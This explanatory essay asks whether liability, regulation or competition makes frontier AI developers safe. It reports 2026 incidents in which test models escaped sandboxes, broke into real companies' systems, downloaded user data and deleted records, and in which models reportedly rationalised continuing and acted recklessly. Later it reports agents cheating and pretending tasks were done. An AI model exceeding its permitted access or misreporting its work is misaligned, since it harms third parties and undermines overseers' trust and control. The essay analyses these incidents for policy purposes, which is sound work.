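# Can government regulation make frontier AI developers safe where market incentives do not? Producer responsibility and its limits

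## Who frontier developers are and what it means to hold them responsible

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models can harm people who never bought them or agreed to anything. Lawyers, economists and legislators therefore argue over whether the state should require the companies to pay for such harm or to prevent it, and whether either would do more for safety than competition does. Most of the legal tools are old. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. *Compulsory insurance* requires a company to insure itself against that liability. A *mandatory standard* is a legal rule for how a developer builds, tests, secures or reports on its models, and it applies whether or not harm occurs. *Pre-release approval* means that a developer may not release a model until a government body has allowed it.

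A model is a large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or an instruction into a series of actions on a computer. Older commercial models mostly did one job, such as steering a car or reading a medical scan. Frontier developers build foundation models, which they train first on much of the text on the internet and then improve with further training. A single foundation model can write software, do research and carry out plans online. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the companies that dominate the field, several of them in close partnership with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers tend to use computing power instead. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to models trained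 with more than 10^26 computing operations.

### Whom a model can harm

Customers have a contract with the developer. They can read the terms, ask for a warranty if they are big enough to get one, and take their business elsewhere. A *third party*, someone harmed by a model who is neither its developer nor its customer, can do none of this. For example, the owner of a website hacked with a model's help cannot threaten to switch to a safer supplier, because they were never the developer's customer.

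Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is harder to apply to harms spread across society. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives election interference and damage to the information environment as examples of harm that does not translate easily into personal injury or property damage. Such harms may leave everyone somewhat worse off without giving any one person a case worth bringing.

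Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already gives third parties some protection. It imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' computer systems during security tests. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests and did not know about them.

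Developers run such tests before a release to learn how well a model can attack computers. They set up a fictional target and instruct the model to break in. For some of this work they hire an *independent evaluator*, an outside body that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices. All three companies used a firm called Irregular. The models were supposed to be offline, but a setup error connected them to the internet. Through bad luck or poor checking, the name Irregular's engineers had invented for one fictional target also matched a real web domain, according to the firm's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

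On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its July 30 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes intrusions at three unnamed organizations, the earliest dating to April. Anthropic had notified them three days before the report, and the two it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. One of the three was a security company that the model had never selected as a target and had no information about.

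On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also gave a more serious account of an earlier incident, in which it had described a model getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had published that description in July, and in September it reported that the same model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

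Meta disclosed much less. On August 5, it confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service, and it attributed the internet access to Irregular's error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026) but would not give further details of what the model did (WUWM radio interview, 2026).

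Google's case took the longest to become public. Its main model, Gemini, entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google said that it had made sure the three companies knew, that they suffered no damage, and that the model's behavior was not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions or values (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). It did not think public disclosure was necessary, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

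Adding these counts together could count the same owner more than once, because Irregular found that models from several of its clients had targeted the same real domain. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that its models had also exploited a real website in an Irregular test. The incidents are also poor evidence of how often a publicly released model would do this, because Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards that come with the released versions and told them to attack something. The incidents are better evidence of what happens when a developer's decision injures a stranger.

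### Externality and producer responsibility

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The developers decided to run the tests and stood to gain from the results, while the owners of the systems had to do part of the cleanup. A company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing harm to others. Other people can also benefit, as when a test teaches the whole industry something and the developer isn't paid for it. Ramakrishnan thinks these benefits matter for the choice of legal rule, because making a company pay for all the harm it does, with no credit for the good, could discourage worthwhile activity.

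*Producer responsibility* is the principle that whoever makes a product must bear the cost of the harm it does or of preventing that harm. For a long time the courts did not accept it. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected the claim of a driver injured when a mail coach broke down, because the man responsible for maintaining the coach had a contract with the Postmaster General, not with the driver.

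*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) removed that barrier in New York, and other states followed. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the maker of a product that will be dangerous if carelessly made owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use it, and that buying the wheel from a supplier did not excuse Buick from inspecting it. A developer that points to its outside tester's setup error makes an argument like Buick's. The parallel is loose, since Irregular supplied a service and the developers had not sold anyone the models under test.

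MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, because he sued for *negligence*, which makes a defendant liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The California Supreme Court dropped that requirement for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him on the forehead. Justice Roger Traynor held the manufacturer to *strict liability*, which is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careful. He reasoned that the companies that put defective products on the market should bear the cost of such injuries, because the people who get hurt are powerless to protect themselves. Six years later, in *Elmore v. American Motors*, the same court extended the rule to bystanders.

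Europe adopted strict product liability through legislation. The thalidomide disaster, in which a drug taken during pregnancy left thousands of children with severe birth defects, did much to prompt it. Under the European product liability directive of 1985, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. The directive also includes a defense that would appeal to an AI company. A producer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defense.

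None of this law was written for frontier models. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that American courts, so far as they have ruled at all, have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one, a question that current lawsuits may reopen. The 1985 directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, so a business whose database was raided could not claim under it. Its 2024 replacement covers software and also the loss of data, though only data not used for professional purposes. The companies in the 2026 incidents seem better suited to a claim of ordinary negligence, which is roughly what MacPherson had in 1916.

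### Acting after the harm or before it

Liability applies after someone has been hurt and regulation applies before, but both are meant to influence the precautions a developer takes in advance. For example, Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Liability leaves the company to decide whether to take these precautions. If someone is hurt, a court decides whether omitting them was careless and what the victim lost, and the hope is that the prospect of paying damages persuades the company to take them. Under regulation, an official writes the precautions into a rule, and a developer that skips them is in breach even if no model ever gets out.

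The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) set out the standard framework for choosing between liability and regulation. It compares them on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. On that basis, Shavell thought it sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability, but he wanted direct limits on heavily regulated activities, especially those with large hazards to health or the environment.

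A little arithmetic shows how liability loses its force. Suppose an accident has probability *p* and would do harm *h*. Society's expected loss is *p* × *h*. If the victim successfully sues with probability *q*, and the developer has assets *a*, the developer's expected bill is only

*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *a*).

A 1% chance of a $40 million harm is an expected loss of $400,000. If only one victim in four sues and wins, the developer expects to pay $100,000, so it has no financial reason to buy a $300,000 precaution that would remove the danger entirely. Regulation could require the precaution, but the regulator may not know the probability or size of the harm and may require the wrong one. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) showed that when some injurers escape liability and regulators lack information, neither tool is necessarily better, and using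 both is generally an improvement.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense when the company understands its risks better than officials do. Frontier developers have the models, the logs and most of the specialists. But Anthropic did not find a January intrusion until August, and its view of what had gone wrong changed within six weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. It withdrew that assessment in September, after concluding that its models had read the evidence selectively to justify continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It also admitted that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe.

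A government body can sometimes monitor models quite well. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in one of its own tests, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed models acting outside their permitted bounds three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. But the institute was monitoring its own test, which is easier than inspecting someone else's. Finding risks also depends on someone wanting to look for them, and Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new ones.

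**Whether the developer can pay.** Google and Meta can afford to compensate the owners of a few websites, but they might be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe. Lawyers call a defendant that could not pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages beyond a company's total worth gives it no extra financial reason to take care. How much weight to give this test depends on how likely very large harms are, which people who work on AI disagree about a great deal.

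The 2026 incidents suggest that a developer might escape suit for harm its model causes. The two organizations that Anthropic first reached did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and people do not sue over a break-in they have not noticed. A victim who did notice would still have to show whose model was responsible. That could be hard for the owner of a domain that several companies' models had visited, especially when an outside tester's mistake had also contributed. However, each of these intrusions left records, and the developers or their tester eventually notified the owners. The victim of a thief who used a model to steal bank logins would have less evidence.

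Shavell counts lawyers' fees, litigants' time and the upkeep of the courts among the costs of liability. Most of these arise only when somebody sues, while a regulator needs a budget every year, even if nothing goes wrong. With so few frontier developers, the regulator would not need many inspectors, but it would have to compete with the developers to hire them. Lawsuits would not be cheap either. Anthropic's second search for intrusions covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and it had its own model review 9.2 million of them. It then gave METR, an independent evaluator, an initial eight weeks to investigate four incidents. Opposing experts in a trial might each want to repeat much of that work. The courts are probably cheaper if serious incidents stay rare, but a permanent inspectorate could cost less than litigating each incident if they become common.

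## Why competition buys too little safety, and how much it does buy

Courts and inspectors cost money, so the case for either depends on how much safety frontier developers would buy without them. They would buy some, since unreliable models lose customers and a disaster would hurt the company that caused it. But they would probably buy too little, for four reasons. Much of the harm falls on third parties, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals who did not pay for it. Buyers cannot observe how safe a model is. And a company that slows down to be careful loses ground to companies that don't.

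### Costs and benefits that fall on others

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm over the next year from 2% to 1%. Society's expected loss drops from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. A company that bears a tenth of the harm would save only $10 million in expected losses, so it won't buy the precaution. It would have to expect to bear at least half of the harm, or $5 billion, before the precaution paid for itself. Companies bear harm through lost customers and falling share prices as well as damages, and much of the dispute over regulation is about how much of the harm they bear.

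A company doesn't capture all the benefit of its model, either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company deciding when to release a technology that may turn out to be unsafe. If the company has no rivals, its interest matches society's only when two ratios are equal. The first is the harm it doesn't pay for divided by the harm it does. The second is its customers' gain, after subtracting the price, divided by its profit. A company that pays for a tenth of the harm leaves nine dollars unpaid for every dollar it pays, so its customers would have to gain nine dollars for every dollar of profit. This is a fair defense of a company that releases a very useful model without paying for all the harm, but not of one that skips the $50 million precaution, which prevents the same harm however much customers like the product.

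Safety research has a similar problem. Imagine a $50 million project that finds a better way to catch models going outside their permitted bounds, and that would save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses. The project is worth $100 million to the industry, but no single company would pay for it, and each would be happy to read about it in a rival's paper. A developer could keep the method secret to gain an edge, but then the other four would go without it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers, together with the high upfront cost of the research, among the reasons why the industry does too little of it. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and argues for compulsory insurance.)

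A safety warning can also lead rivals to speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the problem behind that remark: publishing proof of a danger prompts defenders to act, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. The rival then decides whether to speed up. In the model, laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if it does, so they withhold their proof more often.

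Paying laboratories to report would bring more warnings, but under a wide range of conditions in Ding's model it would also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. More reassuringly, Ding also finds that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its published warnings lower the overall risk, even counting the rival's response, because otherwise it would have kept quiet. This guarantee can fail if the laboratory gets some other reward for the warning. Ding has subsidies in mind, but good publicity might work the same way, so it matters whether Anthropic's announcement was partly marketing.

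### What buyers can see

A business can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes decent software at a reasonable price, but not how it will behave in the rare situations where it could do serious damage. Even the developer may have only a rough idea. If buyers can't tell a careful developer's model from a careless one's, they won't pay more for it, and the careful developer can't recover what it spent on safety.

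Better information would solve only part of this problem. Trout separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people, and argues that markets discipline companies much better when their buyers get hurt. A bank might learn that a model is slightly more likely than competing models to help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, and still buy it because the attack would harm the hospital and not the bank.

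The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) saw the same mismatch across the industry. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

### Racing to the precipice

A developer that falls behind can lose more than the sales it misses during the delay. Choi and colleagues list several reasons: users' questions and corrections help improve the next version, a company with a better internal model can do its own research faster, and customers who have built their work around one company's agents find it expensive to switch. In their model of two rival companies, the advantage of being ahead can push both to release early, even though they would make more money in total by waiting. The risk of early release grows as the companies'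 technologies become more alike, because if one is safe then the other probably is too, and a company that waited would already have lost the customers to its rival.

In the same model, competition can also make companies too cautious. If their own tests are poor and a rival's release would show whether the technology is safe, each company has a reason to wait and let the other take the risk. If the technology is dangerous enough, no company releases it early, with or without competition.

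In the best-known model of the race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

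A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so when µ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has now added ε to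 the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams an 80% risk. Extra competitors raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win anyway. It therefore has less to lose from cutting corners, while the gain from cutting them stays the same.

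If everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the second-best by Δ, the second team could overtake by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety to *s* = Δ/*e*, the point at which the second team would rather lose than take such a risk. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. The leader wins either way, so it gave up that safety only to hold its position. More teams make this worse, because the average gap between the top two, µ/(*n* + 1), shrinks as *n* grows.

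The table shows the risk of disaster at maximum enmity (*e* = 1), worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the risk most in the third row. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities have no reason to take any risk, but if they can see each other's, they run a 42% chance of disaster. Adding competitors doesn't always make disaster more likely, though. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

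### What the race model leaves out

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and each team chooses its level of safety once. It leaves out courts, regulators and customers who prefer safe products. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival, which is a strange assumption if the disaster might kill everybody.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that last assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad, each may want to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to catch up. When the two are nearly level and worry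 less about catastrophe, both race. The model is of states rather than companies, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But for companies too, whether racing is in their own interest depends on how much they fear catastrophe. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

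*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. The hazard depends on how far the leading company has gone. Each further step raises a company's profit by some percentage but puts everything it has at risk, so it stops when the chance of ruin outweighs the gain. If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If they have too little trust in each other's rationality, they race forever in every equilibrium.

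Knowing that a rival is close behind makes a company take more risks, but seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer for the company to stop too. If companies can quickly detect when a rival stops, though, each may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if everyone else paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better than the 2013 model, in which teams cannot stop together.

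The original finding about the number of companies still holds in recent work, with some conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a disaster would hit a company whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each company more resources can make the race safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many.

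All of this is theory, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by Fernández Domingos and Han, reports an experiment in which people raced in pairs. It analyzes the choices of 338 players. In each round a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make players safer, but those facing 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

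In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. This held in every version of the analysis. Falling behind, the effect named in the paper's title, was a weaker predictor and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. So the experiment gives more support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking than to the idea that people take more risks when they fall behind. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a developer can put other people at risk.

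Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17%, assuming no new precautions. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, competition was no longer among the risks they rated above 10%. These are averages of opinions, but they suggest that experts see competition as one of the more fixable problems.

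### How voluntary promises have fared

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a company can slow its rivals by credibly committing to develop more slowly and safely. Several developers have tried something like this by publishing a *safety framework*, which states the risks they test for and what they will do if a model shows them, and competition has tested how credible those promises are.

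In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

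The conditions limit how far OpenAI could follow a careless competitor, but the clause still makes one company's safety depend on another's, which is the mechanism in the race models. The clause could help if rivals took it as a warning that they would gain nothing by cutting corners. But a careless company might just as easily take it as permission, since it would no longer be the only one with weaker safeguards.

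Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that Anthropic saw little sense in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

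The argument has some force, because if a careful company drops out, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and third parties may be worse off. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot be used to test this, because all its teams have the same attitude to risk. But the pledge had been most valuable as a promise to stop even when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months because of that expense. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a voluntary policy, because they know the company can change it whenever it likes.

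An agreement among all the leading companies could avoid the problem of going first. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an external auditor who would assess whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

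The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it would introduce its controls. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

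A company that misses these deadlines faces embarrassment but no penalty. The companies will probably meet most of them, because they are easy to meet. Hiring an auditor need not delay a model, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to hold back a dangerous one. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, they would need to see what their rivals are doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but an audit report that goes only to a company's own board doesn't give rivals that information. The accord could still be a useful first draft of a law. According to its text, it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations.

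### Why developers are careful anyway

Companies have their own reasons to be careful, and these may be stronger than the example of the $50 million precaution suggests. The failure of a promise to pause doesn't prove that they neglect safety. The company in the example expected to bear $1 billion of a $10 billion harm. If it also expected to lose $4 billion of future business, its share would reach half and it would buy the precaution without any new law. Rugaber and colleagues report that the top tech companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. It is easy to imagine a company with so much at stake losing $4 billion of business after its model caused a disaster.

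But concern for reputation only encourages safety if people find out whose model caused the harm. Google did not think it needed to disclose its model's intrusions in 2026, and customers can't react to incidents they don't know about. Trout compares a major AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and warns that it would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company therefore bears only part of the reputational damage from its own accidents. It also has a selfish reason to want its rivals regulated, which may help explain why some AI executives ask for rules while investing billions to compete.

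Business customers should reward at least one kind of safety. A company that lets an AI agent work in its accounts or software doesn't want it to cheat and pretend the job is done. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public "Frontier Hazard Tracker" that compares how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

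No law required OpenAI to get its cheating rate below 1%, so something else made the effort worthwhile. But markets should be best at fixing problems like cheating, which hurts the customer first, and developers still released models that cheat in more than half of the tests. Buyers have even less reason to complain about harm to strangers. Rates also vary within companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate of another Google model. Buyers had no such tracker before December, so a better test of the market will be whether the worst models now lose customers or improve.

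Fear of disaster is harder to observe, but developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. This is stronger evidence than a pledge, because OpenAI held back a finished product while its rivals kept selling theirs. But the delay was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, came out in mid-November.

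The timing also makes OpenAI's motive hard to determine. The news came two months after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the day before the White House meeting. OpenAI may have feared a disaster, but it may also have feared lawsuits, new laws or more headlines. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that, months before the break-in, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models while executives pushed for faster testing. If both accounts are right, OpenAI became more careful after a public failure. A company can learn a lot from a small accident this way, but the market offers much less protection if the first serious accident is the $10 billion one.

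## How liability makes a developer pay for harm

Liability can make a frontier developer careful before its first serious accident only if the developer expects to pay for the damage. That depends on what a victim would have to prove. Victims can sue for negligence. Lawyers also propose three kinds of claim that don't formally depend on the developer's carelessness: product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for what another did. Ramakrishnan concludes that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

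### A negligence claim, step by step

In one of the intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2026, its model got into a live database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If the owner of the database sued, the claim would fail unless the owner proved that Anthropic owed it a duty of care, that Anthropic breached the duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss is of a kind for which courts award damages.

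This claim would probably fail on duty. The general duty to take reasonable care is much narrower for purely financial losses, such as an investigator's bill or a week of lost sales. American courts mostly refuse to let strangers sue over such losses, partly because a single mistake can cost thousands of businesses a little money each. Deleting records resembles damaging property, but judges have disagreed about whether data counts as tangible property. Copying data is less like property damage, because it leaves the original in place.

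Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". He imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. A human fraudster would owe the consumer the money, but a model can't owe anything. The developer had no duty to protect the consumer from financial loss, so nobody has to compensate the consumer.

Breach would be easier. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if

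*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss. If checking the test system's connections would have cost $20,000 and removed a 5% chance of a $2 million loss, skipping the check was careless, because the expected loss was $100,000. Anthropic itself wrote that such a check would have helped. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, a defense that the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expects developers to use. That defense gets weaker with every incident. A developer whose model does the same thing in 2027 will have trouble explaining why it was surprised.

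Causation also looks provable, at least when the developer has kept its logs. Anthropic would blame Irregular, the testing firm whose setup error connected the model to the internet. But two careless companies can both cause the same harm, so this argument is more likely to reduce Anthropic's share of the damages than to eliminate it.

The hacked company's workers, its shareholders, and customers whose data was exposed might also sue over the same intrusion, according to the Independent Tribune. Federal courts require a concrete injury, so customers would have a hard time there if nobody had misused their data. Some victims won't want to sue. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, although he also said he feared cyberattacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable for them.

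The database owner might do better under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. It lets victims recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the damage, financial losses that negligence law tends to leave out. However, the act requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program broke in and no human meant it to. At a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that lawmakers had written this requirement for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

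### Claims that don't depend on carelessness

The table is based on the definitions in the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). Under every form of liability, the victim also has to prove causation and damage.

| Form of liability | What else the victim must prove | Does taking care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty and failed to take reasonable care | Yes |
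| Product liability | The developer sold a product, and the product was defective | Formally no, but courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was reasonable |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is unusual and highly risky even when done carefully | No |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a tort while doing the employer's work | The employer's own care is no defense |

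Product liability would not help the database owner much, because the law was designed for things that companies sell, and nobody had bought the copy of the model that Anthropic was testing. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about models that developers use internally, stolen models and many of the models that developers give away. He thinks these gaps are serious because developers use their most powerful models internally before anyone else can.

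Blasting with explosives is the classic abnormally dangerous activity. A demolition company pays for the neighbor's cracked walls even if it did everything right, because blasting can crack walls however carefully people do it. The database owner would have to show that testing a model's hacking skills can also cause harm even when done carefully. But the test would probably have harmed nobody if somebody had checked that the model was offline, so the better the owner's evidence of carelessness, the weaker this claim becomes. The claim is also weaker because the doctrine is aimed at physical harm.

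Vicarious liability comes closest to most people's intuition about who should pay. Suppose a security firm tells an employee to break into a practice network, and he breaks into a real company's network by mistake. He has committed a trespass, since a mistake about whose property it is doesn't excuse him, and the firm must pay. The same claim would fail if a model had broken in, because a model is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents. They would then have to decide who the employer is, which is easy when a developer runs its own test but much harder when a shop rents a model from a developer, gives it instructions and lets it talk to customers.

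California's Assembly Bill 316 stops companies that develop or use an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the system, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim.

### Precautions nobody has thought of

Strict liability can cover more than explosives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts or legislatures to put it at the center of AI policy. His main argument is that developers should look for safety improvements that no regulator, judge or rival has yet suggested.

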